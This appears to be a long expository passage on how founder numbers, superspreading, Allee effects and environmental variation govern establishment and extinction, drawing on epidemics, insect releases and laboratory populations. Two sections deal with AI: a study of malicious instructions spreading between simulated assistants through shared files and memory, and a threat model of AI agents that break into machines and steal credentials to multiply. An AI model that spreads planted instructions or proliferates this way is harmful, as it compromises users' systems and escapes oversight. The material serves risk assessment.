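The value of k also depends on how people behave. The COVID-19 compendium's best estimate is 0.1 to 0.2 without interventions and 0.4 to 1 under distancing, tracing or lockdown. Measures that stop large gatherings plausibly make the distribution more even by removing the biggest superspreading events. The estimate without interventions applies to an infection that arrives unnoticed. At R = 2, it implies 14 to 26 founders for a 95 per cent chance of establishment, while the estimate under restrictions implies five to eight.

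The value of k depends on the surrounding population as well as on the infectious people. In *Turbulent Epidemics*, Müller, Lorke and colleagues (2026) compared simulations with German case data from the COVID-19 winter wave of 2020/21. The simulations reproduced the observed unevenness only when contacts were clustered and some parts of the population were more susceptible than others. A person may infect many others because of where they were, so k may differ for an arrival in another town.

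### Cells that release viruses one by one or in a burst

The same problem arises for a virus inside the body, with infected cells in place of infected people. A cell's offspring are the cells that its virus particles infect. Pearson, Krapivsky and Perelson (2011), in *Stochastic Theory of Early Viral Infection*, compared two ways of releasing particles, using HIV as their model. A cell either releases particles one at a time until it dies or releases them all at death. In both cases, a cell produces ten infectious particles on average, and each has about a one in three chance of infecting another cell, so R0 is about 3.3. Equations that track only averages therefore give the same result for both.

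Starting from a single virus particle, the infection died out in 76.7 per cent of about 430,000 simulations with continuous release and in 67.4 per cent of about 307,000 with bursts. The difference looks small because two-thirds of the first particles disappear before infecting any cell, so the method of release can't affect them. If the infection starts from an infected cell instead, the same model gives an extinction probability of 30 per cent with continuous release and 2 per cent with bursts.

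The continuous-release cells are less reliable because their lifespans vary, so the number of new cells they infect follows a geometric distribution. A bursting cell always releases ten copies, and all ten fail only about 2 per cent of the time. But surviving infections grew more slowly with bursts, taking 2.5 days on average to reach 32 infected cells, compared with 1.8 days with continuous release.

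Releasing offspring in a single burst rather than steadily need not change a replicator's chance of extinction. *The reproduction number and its probability distribution for stochastic viral dynamics* (Williams, Carruthers and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model in which bursting cells also build up particles at a constant rate, so a cell that dies early releases fewer. The total output per cell then has the same distribution under both kinds of release, and so does the number of cells infected, which makes the extinction probability identical. Pearson and colleagues found a difference because their bursting cells all had the same output.

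If the immune system kills infected cells, bursting becomes worse for the virus than continuous release. A cell killed early has already released some particles if release is continuous, but none if they leave only when the cell bursts. For some rates of killing, each infected cell infects fewer than one new cell on average with bursting but more than one with continuous release, so only the bursting virus is certain to die out.

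Williams and colleagues also show how a negative binomial distribution can arise. If a cell releases particles at a constant rate while passing through several stages of equal average length, and nothing kills it early, k equals the number of stages. One stage gives the geometric distribution, and many stages give something close to the Poisson. Since there is always at least one stage, this kind of variation in lifespan can't push k below one. A k of 0.16, as in SARS, requires large differences in something else, such as how many people each patient meets or how infectious each patient is.

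### Instructions that spread between AI assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) estimated R, k and the generation interval for malicious instructions that spread between simulated AI assistants. The generation interval is the time between an infection and the infections it causes. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants couldn't message one another. An assistant became infected when it read a file containing the instructions and stored them in its memory. It could then write them into later files, which other people's assistants read.

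The replicator in this study is the set of instructions, and the assistants are its hosts. No model copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the study's figures on how the instructions spread can't serve as reproduction numbers for AI agents that copy themselves to new machines.

The team ran four language models in three simulated communities of 30 assistants, with three planted files in each. The table gives R for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, when most others were still uninfected. The values in the last column were calculated from the study's R and k using the negative binomial extinction equation.

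| Model used by the assistants | Early R | k | Median generation interval (time steps) | Implied extinction probability for one infected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | Above 1,000 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 10 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 10 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.71 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the instructions are less likely to die out among the Luna assistants than among the Kimi assistants, even though R is much lower among the Luna assistants. No Luna assistant infected more than three others, whereas one Kimi assistant infected 19. But the estimates are fragile. The Kimi figure is based on only 25 early infections, and excluding the most prolific one lowers R from 2.1 to about 1.4.

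The study's own simulations give two reasons to distrust the last column. First, in 36 smaller communities, chains of infection ended sooner with Luna than with Kimi. After a correction for runs that stopped too early, each step led to another 71 per cent of the time with Luna and 84 per cent with Kimi. Second, the implied probabilities predict that about three of the 12 runs in the larger communities would have died out if each planted file had infected one assistant and the three lines had been independent. None died out, even though four of the 36 assistants that received a planted file never became infected.

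One likely cause is that the fitted k includes assistants infected late, when few clean ones remained and there was little time left to infect them. Overall, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of infections. Among those infected by step 30, the figures were 43 and 62 per cent, so reproduction was still unequal, but less so.

Files also remain in circulation after an assistant has read them. In one DeepSeek run, the first assistant to read a planted file resisted it, but three others later read the same file and became infected. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the introduction had failed when the first reader resisted. In another run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps.

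The generation interval mostly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant a turn, so it has no direct equivalent in days. The values of R also depend on a server the attacker controlled, which restored the instructions to full strength in each new file. In a separate test with another DeepSeek model and no such server, infected assistants left the instructions out of 32 per cent of their files at the first step and about 65 per cent at the next two.

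## How to test whether a minimum number of founders is needed

The calculations so far assume that a founder's prospects don't depend on how many others arrive with it. For many animals they do, because a few scattered individuals struggle to find mates or fend off predators. If this effect is strong enough, small groups shrink on average even where a large group would grow. An assessor who measured R0 in a thriving population would then greatly overestimate the chance that a handful of founders establishes.

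### Two curves for the chance of establishment

For n independent founders, the chance of establishment is 1 − qⁿ, and each extra founder adds less to it than the one before. With q = 0.5, the first founder adds 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. A graph of the chance against the number of founders is therefore concave, steepest at the start and then flattening.

The graph can be S-shaped if each copy does worse in a small group. Suppose copies reproduce and disappear at constant rates with an R0 of 2, except that R0 is 0.8 when fewer than ten copies are alive.

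| Founders | Chance of establishment, R0 always 2 | Chance of establishment, R0 of 0.8 below ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 99% |

In the last column, the tenth founder raises the chance of establishment by 18 percentage points, about seven times as much as the first. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 12 founders instead of five.

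A simple test is to double the number of founders. If founders succeed or fail independently, a group of 2n fails only when both halves fail, so its failure rate should be the square of the rate for n. In the last column of the table, five founders fail 80 per cent of the time, so ten should fail 64 per cent of the time if they are independent, but they fail only 18 per cent of the time. A failure rate well below the square is evidence that founders help one another.

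If the failure rate for ten founders is above the square of the rate for five, that doesn't show that founders act independently, because differences between sites raise the rate for ten relative to the square. Suppose that every introduction fails at half the sites, and that five founders fail 20 per cent of the time at the others. Five founders then fail 60 per cent of the time overall. Ten independent founders fail 52 per cent of the time, well above the 36 per cent given by squaring 60 per cent. Differences between sites can therefore hide a benefit of larger groups.

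Researchers often plot founder numbers on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the number by ten. On such an axis, the curve 1 − qⁿ is S-shaped even though it assumes no minimum number of founders. An S-shaped curve can therefore suggest a minimum only when founder numbers are plotted on an ordinary scale.

### Weak and strong Allee effects

An Allee effect is a rise in growth per individual as a population gets larger. The name comes from the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. A simple equation for the growth rate per individual is

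r(1 − N/K)(N − A)/K,

where N is the population size, K is the number that the place can support, r sets the pace and A is the threshold.

If A is above zero, the Allee effect is strong, and populations smaller than A shrink on average. With K = 100, A = 20 and r = 1 per year, a population of 10 shrinks at 9 per cent a year and a population of 60 grows at 16 per cent. Without chance events, 19 founders would always die out and 21 would always grow to 100.

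If A is below zero, the Allee effect is weak. With A = −5, the growth rate is about 6 per cent a year for a single individual and 28 per cent for 50. Small populations still grow, though more slowly, so there is no minimum number of founders.

Chance blurs the threshold, because a lucky group of 15 can grow past 20 and an unlucky group of 25 can fall below it. Most theory of Allee effects had left chance out, as Dennis noted in a university seminar. *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (Dennis, 2002) examined the probability that a population falls to a given low size before it reaches a given high size. It showed that the graph of this probability against the starting number has an inflection point, where the curve changes the direction it bends, exactly at the threshold.

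The reason is easiest to see with the opposite probability, P(n), that a population of n reaches the high size first. Let m(n) be the average rate of change at size n and v(n) the variance of the random changes. The chance of success now must equal the average of the chances an instant later, which gives

½v(n)P″(n) + m(n)P′(n) = 0.

P′, the slope of the curve, is positive because a larger start makes establishment more likely. P″ shows which way the curve bends, and it must have the opposite sign to m. Below A the population shrinks on average, so m is negative and the curve gets steeper. Above A, m is positive and the curve flattens. The variance affects how gradual this change is, but not where it happens.

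Dennis points out that ordinary luck in births and deaths can't produce this pattern without an Allee effect. A weak Allee effect can't produce it either, since m stays positive at every size below K. But doubling the number of founders can reveal a weak effect, because each founder still does better in the larger group.

### Why small groups may do worse

*Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects* (Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2021) lists several causes, and failure to find a mate is among the best known. Even if every animal finds all the others, a small group may contain only one sex. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, this happens in half of all pairs, one in eight groups of four and fewer than one in 100 groups of eight.

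Predators are another reason a colony may need a minimum number of founders. Animals in a group may defend one another and can produce more young than the local predators can eat. If spiders eat 50 eggs a week, a colony that lays 40 a week loses them all, while one that lays 400 loses an eighth. Some animals also feed more efficiently in groups or improve their surroundings together.

None of these disadvantages necessarily makes the population shrink. Williams and colleagues distinguish a component Allee effect, in which low numbers reduce one part of an individual's success, from a demographic Allee effect, in which they reduce the population's growth per head. A female in a sparse population may meet fewer males but have more food, and so lay as many fertile eggs as she would in a dense one. Showing that lone females often fail to mate is therefore not enough to show that a minimum number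 of founders is needed.

### What happened when researchers released different numbers

The best evidence comes from deliberate releases, because the researchers know how many founders arrived and can see the failures. Berggren (2001), in *Persistence of Introduced Populations of Roesel's Bush-Cricket Metrioptera roeseli*, released groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 bush-crickets on 70 patches of grassland in Sweden, at least two kilometres apart and outside the species' existing range. Each group had equal numbers of males and females, all too young to have mated.

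A year later, Berggren found calling males at 7 per cent of the patches that had received one pair and at 64 per cent of those that had received 16 pairs. If each pair independently has a 7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 16 pairs should succeed 69 per cent of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁶). That is close to the 64 per cent she found, so these figures show no sign that a pair does better when released with others. But the 7 per cent probably represents a single success in about 14 releases. With two successes, the prediction would have been 92 per cent, and with none it would have been zero.

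Berggren also cites an earlier experiment that found no Allee effect in this species even at 1 per cent of normal density, because the insects changed how they moved and still found mates. She recommends releasing at least 32 individuals for a high chance of success. Groups of four also founded lasting populations, and even one pair could succeed, so 32 is not a threshold. Two years after the releases, all the patches that had received a pair seemed empty, but a year later the insects were back at 20 per cent of the patches she was still surveying. Their eggs can take two years to hatch, so an introduction that seems to have failed may only be dormant.

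In New Zealand, Memmott, Craze and colleagues released psyllids, small sap-sucking insects that attack a weed, at 55 sites along a 135-kilometre line. They tested releases of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects at ten sites each, and releases of 270 at five sites. Six years later, 22 colonies remained. Larger releases were more likely to establish, but the number released affected survival only in the first year. Colonies that survived that year had a 96 per cent chance of surviving from then on, unless something destroyed the site. Some releases of two and four insects lasted five years.

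Most of the psyllid colonies shrank in their first year and then grew exponentially. If there were a fixed threshold for growth, a colony that shrank from 30 insects to ten should then do even worse. The first-year losses more likely came from the release itself, for example because insects scattered or settled badly.

In *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions*, Grevstad (1999) released 20, 60, 180 or 540 leaf beetles of two species at 36 sites in New York State to control purple loosestrife, an invasive plant. Over three years, larger releases were more likely to establish and had higher growth rates. If founders succeeded or failed independently, larger releases would establish more often but would not have higher growth rates. Grevstad also released 20 single females that were already carrying eggs, and one of them founded a population that lasted for the three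 generations of the study. So even if these beetles have a threshold, a population founded by a single female can sometimes pass it by chance.

Fauvergue and Hopper (2009), in *French wasps in the New World*, followed eight populations of a parasitic wasp for three generations in the United States and also reported a demographic Allee effect. Williams and colleagues count two earlier release experiments with such an effect and two without, one of which is the psyllid study. An insect population may therefore need a minimum number of founders, but this should not be assumed without evidence.

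### What the pooled experiments show

In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (2018), Cassey, Delean and colleagues combined 56 studies of introduced plants and animals. Introductions with more founders were more likely to establish, at every scale from field plots to the whole world. The relation was somewhat weaker for plants, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner.

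Cassey and colleagues had the outcome of each introduction in 11 experimental studies. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 11.1 (95 per cent interval 7.0 to 18.5). The chance of success rose most between 10 and 100 founders. They therefore recommend keeping accidental releases of a species to fewer than ten individuals, but warn that some risk remains even then.

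Independent founders can produce a critical range of ten to 100 even without a threshold. If founders are independent, having ten times as many multiplies the odds of success by at least ten, and by more once success is common. For example, if ten founders succeed 20 per cent of the time, 100 should succeed 89 per cent of the time, a 33-fold rise in the odds. A strong Allee effect would usually make the rise steeper. The measured rise is at the low end of what independence predicts, so the pooled data show no sign of a general threshold. They can't rule one out for a particular species, because differences between the test populations could have flattened the curve.

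### Why field data rarely settle the question

Both chance extinction and an Allee effect make small releases fail more often, so a higher failure rate for small groups is not by itself evidence of a threshold. Measurements of growth per head are more informative, but they are least accurate when there are few animals. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the two explanations were hard to separate even under good conditions.

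In one experiment, researchers released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 unmated leaf beetles at each of 30 isolated sites in New Zealand, with five sites for each number. Every site had about a square metre of potted host plants in similar condition. A release counted as established if it produced pupae within 19 weeks. Eleven releases failed, all with 16 beetles or fewer.

The observed failures fit well with independent founders and no threshold, even though there appears to be one somewhere between 16 and 32 beetles. If each beetle independently fails to found a lasting line with probability 0.91, about nine of the 20 releases with up to 16 beetles should succeed, and nine did. The same assumption predicts success for 95 per cent of releases of 32 and almost all releases of 64.

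The evidence for an Allee effect therefore comes from growth per head, which rose with the number released and then levelled off or fell. A hump-shaped curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but explained only 17 per cent of the variation between sites. Growth per head may have fallen at high numbers because the patches of food were small.

The calculation may also have created part of the hump. Williams and colleagues took the logarithm of the growth ratio, and because zero has no logarithm, they added 0.001 to each value to keep the failed releases in the analysis. A failure then counts as a growth rate of about −7 or lower, while a tenfold increase counts as only +2.3. Small releases fail more often by chance, so their average is lower even if each beetle does equally well in any group. Leaving out the failures creates the opposite bias, because the small groups that survive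 by luck seem to grow unusually fast.

Dividing the total number of descendants by the total number of founders, with failed releases counted as zero, avoids both biases. For independent founders in similar conditions, this ratio should be the same for every release size, apart from random error. That error can be large when a few founders produce most of the descendants, so a reliable comparison needs many small releases.

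Williams and colleagues concluded that both chance and an Allee effect had contributed. They suspected that spiders and mites ate too many of the eggs and young larvae in small colonies, but they hadn't measured this predation or how many females had mated. They recommended releasing at least 100 beetles at a time, which is sensible under either explanation.

### Using the threshold against the spongy moth

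A strong Allee effect makes eradication easier, because a control campaign doesn't have to kill every individual. Suppose a treatment removes 95 per cent of a colony of 1,000 insects. If the threshold is 100, the remaining 50 will usually die out without further treatment. If there is no threshold and each survivor's line has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, all 50 lines will die out only about one time in 200.

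The spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, is a European insect whose caterpillars strip the leaves from trees in North America. Williams and colleagues include it among the few species with evidence of a demographic Allee effect. Females in the established North American population attract males by scent and can't fly, so mates easily miss each other in a sparse colony.

The United States' Slow the Spread programme exploits this weakness. Its staff use scented traps to find new colonies ahead of the main population. They treat many of these colonies with artificial female scent, which makes it harder for males to find real females. The treatment raises the threshold without killing the moths directly. It works best on sparse colonies, so the programme depends on finding them early.

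### A possible threshold for cooperating AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, propose that shared work could give AI agents a strong Allee effect. They consider agents that break into computers or steal credentials and use them to run more agents. Each member of the population is an active AI system that can help add others, so a copied set of weights doesn't count until it is running and taking part.

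In the model, N agents make one joint attempt at a time, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one. During each attempt, the population also loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because defenders shut them down or their computing budget runs out. The average growth per attempt, as a fraction of the population, is

κp(N) − μ.

The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ.

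To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a constant factor, and they assume that it also solves a constant share of the cases that would otherwise fail. If N agents do N times as much useful work as one, then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)⁻ᵝ,

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, which measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical number

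N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In the example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. The fraction in the formula is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives 463. A group therefore grows on average only if it has more than about 463 agents, although the individual agents in a larger group are no more capable. A safety test with 16 agents would show the group declining on average and miss that a larger group could grow.

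The equation describes the average population, which can mislead when all the agents share the same successes and failures. For example, the break-even rate is 20 per cent if a success adds 50 per cent to the population and 10 per cent disappears during every attempt. The population then grows by 40 per cent after a success and shrinks by 10 per cent after a failure. At the critical number, five attempts are expected to produce one success and four failures, which would leave the population 8 per cent smaller. With these rates, a typical population would need about 1,900 agents to grow, rather than the critical number of 463.

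### How much the critical number depends on the assumptions

The critical number is very sensitive to the collaboration gain, β, because the exponent contains 1/β. The other values in the table are from Crawley and Tanaka's example.

| Collaboration gain β | Share of remaining failures that doubling the group removes | Critical number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | About 2.1 million |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | About 5,800 |
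| 0.035 | 2.4% | 463 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 169 |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 52 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 29 |

The critical number depends almost as much on the losses. With β at 0.035, it would be 82 agents at a break-even rate of 15 per cent and about 2,900 at 25 per cent.

No measurements of agent populations support these values, and Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy. The nearest data they found are OpenAI's results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of one, four and 16 agents. From these, they estimate β at 0.025 to 0.069 for SEC-Bench Pro, which tests writing attacks on known software flaws, and 0.113 to 0.328 for BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches. With the other values from the example, the first range implies a critical number between 88 and about 1,800, and the second between 23 and 45. Each estimate is fitted to only three group sizes, and neither test involves adding agents to a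 population. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than the 16 in its published results for security tasks.

Coordination problems could raise the critical number or make growth impossible at any population size. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, as N⁰·⁷², the critical number in Crawley and Tanaka's example rises from 463 agents to 1,714. In a version where very large groups get in each other's way, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow, and lowering β from 0.035 to below about 0.033 would prevent any population from growing.

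The threshold also depends on how many agents a success adds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that this number is proportional to the size of the group, as when one discovery lets every agent break into a new machine. If a success instead opened a fixed number of places, such as the capacity of one stolen account, a larger group would gain fewer places per member. With the example's values, growth per agent would then fall once the group had more than a few members, and a large group would have no advantage.

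Agents that work alone have no critical number either. If each agent's success rate exceeds μ/κ, the rule for independent founders applies again. Otherwise, adding agents only delays the decline.

If detection rises with numbers, larger groups lose a larger fraction of their agents. In the example, doubling a group of 16 raises its success rate by about two percentage points. If each doubling also raised the break-even rate by one point, the critical number would increase from 463 to about 30,000. If each doubling raised the break-even rate by 2.2 points or more, the success rate would never reach it, and a group of any size would shrink on average.

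## How to separate individual luck from conditions that change for everyone

In the calculations so far, each copy's luck is independent and conditions stay constant. But a cold spring, a lockdown or a security update can raise or lower reproduction for every copy at once. Ecologists use the term demographic stochasticity for random variation in the births and deaths of individuals, and environmental stochasticity for random variation in conditions that affect them all. Extra founders protect well against individual bad luck, because some of them will probably be lucky, but much less against a bad season that they all share.

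Individual luck averages out as the population grows. Suppose that the number of offspring per copy has a variance of 1. The average across N copies then has a variance of 1/N, so it typically deviates from its expected value by 0.32 among ten copies, 0.1 among 100 and 0.01 among 10,000. If good and bad seasons shift every copy's expected number of offspring by 0.1, that shift is the same at every population size. In this example, individual luck matters more than the seasons below 100 copies and less above 100. Melbourne reports in *Demographic stochasticity* that analysts can often ignore individual luck above about 100 individuals, although the figure varies between populations by several orders of magnitude.

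Field records suggest that shared conditions usually cause most of the fluctuation in large populations. Individual luck alone would make fluctuations grow with the square root of the population size. *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment* (Yahalom, Steinmetz and Shnerb, 2019) cites several large studies in which fluctuations grew in direct proportion to population size, as expected if good and bad periods affect everyone.

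### A mean above one that still ends in extinction

In a branching process in a random environment, a random draw before each generation sets the offspring distribution for every copy alive. The copies then reproduce independently according to that distribution. Let m be the mean number of offspring per copy under the conditions drawn. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved that extinction is certain if the expected value of ln(m) is zero or less, or equivalently, if the geometric mean of m, the typical long-run growth factor per generation, is one or less.

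Suppose that m is 3 in good generations and 0.3 in bad ones, and that both are equally likely. The population eventually dies out, even though the ordinary average of m is 1.65, because growth compounds from one generation to the next. A good generation and a bad one together multiply the population by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the long-run growth factor is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95 per generation.

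Starting from 1,000 copies, the expected population after ten generations is about 150,000, but a population with five good and five bad generations falls to 590. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain nine or ten good generations, but they account for 77 per cent of the expected population. The decline can take a long time to show. If we ignore individual luck, about 31 per cent of populations would be larger than at the start after 100 generations, and about 8 per cent after 1,000.

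The biologists Lewontin and Cohen drew attention to this problem in 1969. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, repeats one of their examples, in which a population grows by 10 per cent in nine years out of ten, on average, and shrinks by 70 per cent in the other. Its expected size rises by 2 per cent a year, but its geometric mean growth factor is about 0.97, so it eventually goes extinct.

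A population can survive if the expected value of ln(m) is above zero and conditions in which almost no copy reproduces are rare enough. Sober describes a population of ten that each year either triples or disappears, with equal probability. After three years its expected size is 33.75, but it has a seven in eight chance of having died out. Starting with more founders would not improve those odds, because a bad year removes every copy.

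### Why extra founders help less than expected

Shared conditions, such as the site differences described earlier, make the rule that n founders fail with probability qⁿ too optimistic. Under a given sequence of future conditions, each founder's line dies out with some probability Q. The lines are independent once the sequence is fixed, so all n fail with probability Qⁿ. The overall chance that all n fail is the average of Qⁿ across the possible sequences. In practice, this is what it means for these failure probabilities to form a "moment sequence", as Smith and Wilkinson proved they do.

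Suppose that half of the possible sequences of conditions give each founder's line a 20 per cent chance of dying out, and the other half give it an 80 per cent chance. One founder fails half the time. If ten founders were independent, they would all fail about once in 1,000 introductions. Because they share the same conditions, they all fail 5.4 per cent of the time, almost always when conditions are poor. A 95 per cent chance of establishment therefore requires 11 founders, compared with five if they were independent.

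An assessor who has seen only single-founder introductions can't tell individual luck from conditions that change for everyone, because the overall failure rate is 50 per cent in either case. The same problem arises when identical copies share a weakness that exposes them all to a single event.

### How long an established population lasts

Shared conditions also threaten populations that have already grown large. In *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, Lande (1993) calculated the mean time to extinction for populations exposed to one source of randomness at a time. In his model, a population starts at a ceiling K, the largest number the place can support. Below the ceiling it grows at an average rate r per individual, and it counts as extinct when one individual remains. Lande assumed that r is small and that good and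 bad periods come in no particular order.

If individual luck is the only source of randomness, the mean time to extinction grows almost exponentially with the ceiling, in proportion to

exp(aK)/K, with a = 2r/V₁,

where V₁ is the variance in reproductive success between individuals per unit of time. Raising K therefore lengthens the population's expected life enormously.

For environmental variation, let Vₑ be the variance of the growth rate between periods. It lowers the long-run growth rate from r to r − Vₑ/2, for the same reason that the geometric mean is below the ordinary average. If the long-run rate is still positive, the mean time to extinction follows a power law, growing in proportion to

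Kᶜ, with c = 2r/Vₑ − 1.

Random catastrophes also give a power law. If they occur at rate λ and each lowers the logarithm of the population size by ε, the long-run growth rate is r − λε. When this rate is positive, the mean time to extinction is proportional to K raised to the power β/ε, where β is the positive solution of β/(exp(β) − 1) = λε/r. When the long-run growth rate is negative, the mean time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of K, whatever the source of randomness.

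The table gives the results of Lande's equations for r = 0.1 per year and two ceilings.

| Only source of randomness | Long-run growth rate per year | Mean time to extinction, K = 50 | Mean time to extinction, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual luck, V₁ = 1 | 0.10 | 20,000 years | 210 million years |
| Mild environmental variation, Vₑ = 0.05 | 0.075 | 560,000 years | 4.4 million years |
| Moderate environmental variation, Vₑ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 900 years | 1,900 years |
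| Strong environmental variation, Vₑ = 0.3 | −0.05 | 35 years | 45 years |
| Catastrophes that kill 90%, every 46 years on average | 0.05 | 310 years | 600 years |

Doubling the ceiling multiplies the population's expected lifetime by about 10,000 under individual luck and by about two under moderate environmental variation. The exponent c is 1 for moderate variation and 3 for mild variation. For the catastrophes, it is about 0.55, so doubling a much larger ceiling would lengthen the expected lifetime by only about half.

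At a ceiling of 50, individual luck ends the population much sooner than mild environmental variation does. Lande found that environmental variation becomes the greater threat once the population is large enough, at a size that depends on r, V₁ and Vₑ. He also argued that several earlier writers had been too pessimistic about environmental variation and catastrophes, partly because they assumed a negative long-run growth rate.

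Extinction times vary widely around their mean. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) gives an exponential distribution for the extinction times of stable populations, under both individual luck and environmental variation. The risk per year is then constant, so a population with a mean time to extinction of 900 years has about a 10 per cent chance of dying out within the first century.

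### Corrections to the scaling laws

Lande treated population size as a continuous quantity that changes in many small random steps. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) explain in *Stochastic models of population extinction* that this approximation describes ordinary fluctuations well but in general misjudges the rare large ones that lead to extinction. The approximation is accurate when the population barely grows.

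The constant-rate model of births and deaths shows how large the error is. With a fixed ceiling, the exact value of a is ln(R0), while Lande's formula gives 2(R0 − 1)/(R0 + 1). The two are almost identical at R0 = 1.2. At R0 = 2 they are 0.69 and 0.67, which makes Lande's mean time to extinction too short by a factor of about 14 when K is 100. At R0 = 4, with the same K, the factor is about 100 million. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the true time is even longer than his formula gives.

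The power law for environmental variation needs a more important correction. Lande's equations allow the growth rate to take any value, so the population sometimes declines even if its average growth rate is high, and in large populations these periods of decline determine the time to extinction. Yahalom and colleagues studied a population whose growth rate switches between a good value and a bad one. If the population shrinks in bad periods but grows in the long run, the power law holds. If it still grows in bad periods, the mean time to extinction is again exponential in K, and the growth rate in bad periods largely determines how steeply that time rises with K.

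A population whose growth rate switches between 0.15 and 0.05 is therefore much safer at large sizes than one whose rate switches between 0.25 and −0.05, although both rates average 0.1. Before using the power law, an assessor should find out whether the population shrinks in the worst conditions it is likely to meet.

### Runs of good and bad periods

Smith and Wilkinson assumed that each generation's conditions are independent of the last. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, extended the theory to conditions that tend to persist. Whether extinction is certain still depends on the expected value of ln(m), and so only on the long-run shares of good and bad generations. But their order affects how soon a population dies out and, when survival is possible, its probability.

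Long runs of bad seasons are particularly dangerous soon after an introduction. Suppose 20 founders arrive and the population halves in each bad season. Five bad seasons in a row would reduce the expected number to less than one. If good and bad seasons are equally likely and independent, the chance that the first five are all bad is about 3 per cent. If each season instead has an 80 per cent chance of resembling the one before, the chance rises to about 20 per cent.

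Longer runs of similar conditions also shorten the life of large populations in the model of *Impact of environmental colored noise in single-species population dynamics* (2017). The mean time to extinction grows as a power of the population's maximum size. The exponent is the average growth rate divided by τσ², where σ² is the variance of the environmental variation and τ is the time over which conditions stay correlated. If τ doubles and the variance stays the same, an exponent of 3 falls to 1.5, so doubling the maximum size multiplies the mean time to extinction by about 2.8 instead of 8. The formula fails for small populations, in which individual luck has a large effect.

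Ovaskainen and Meerson caution that studies disagree about whether persistent conditions raise or lower the risk of extinction. The answer depends partly on how long researchers track extinction, because good conditions persist too. In the example with means of 3 and 0.3, extinction is certain as long as conditions keep changing. If they never changed, half of all introductions would have a mean of 3 forever. With a single founder and geometrically distributed offspring numbers, two-thirds of those would survive, so a third of all introductions would succeed. Very long runs of the same conditions come close to this for a while, so they can raise the chance of surviving the first 20 generations even though every population eventually disappears.

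### What flour beetles showed about misattributed variation

Variation in counts alone isn't enough to identify its cause, and attributing it to the wrong one can greatly change the estimated risk. Melbourne and Hastings (2008), in *New stochastic Ricker models show that extinction risk could be much higher*, investigated this with laboratory populations of flour beetles. Their models included chance in individual births and deaths, the random sex of offspring, lasting differences between individuals, and variation in conditions between times or places. Standard models at the time usually left out sex and individual differences.

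In the full model, most of the variation in the beetle populations came from demographic sources, which in this study include sex and individual differences. Simpler models fitted to the same data would have led to the wrong conclusion that environmental variation dominated. Melbourne and Hastings concluded that estimates of extinction risk for natural populations could be too low by orders of magnitude, and a press release from Melbourne's university (CU-Boulder, 2008) put the possible underestimate at up to 100-fold.

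Under Lande's equations, confusing individual luck with shared conditions can greatly change the predicted time to extinction. Suppose a population has a ceiling of 50, and its growth rate near the ceiling averages 0.1 per year with a variance of 0.05. If shared conditions cause the variation, the mean time to extinction is about 560,000 years. If individual luck causes it, V₁ is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, and the mean time is only about 160 years. The two cases look the same at 50 individuals, but at five the variance is still 0.05 if shared conditions cause it and 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 if individual luck does.

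Someone assessing an introduction can easily make the opposite mistake, because the available data often come from small groups. Suppose the growth rate of groups of five averages 0.1 with a variance of 0.2. If the assessor attributes the variance to individual luck, V₁ is 1, and a population with a ceiling of 100 seems likely to last 210 million years. If shared conditions caused the variance instead, it doesn't shrink as the population grows, and the mean time to extinction is about 106 years.

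In *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations*, Drake (2005) used data from 281 laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* given varying amounts of food. He fitted a model to half of them and used it to predict extinctions in the other half. The predictions were accurate once the model let the strength of individual luck vary with population density. Drake concluded that such forecasts are worth using only where there are detailed data on differences in individual success.

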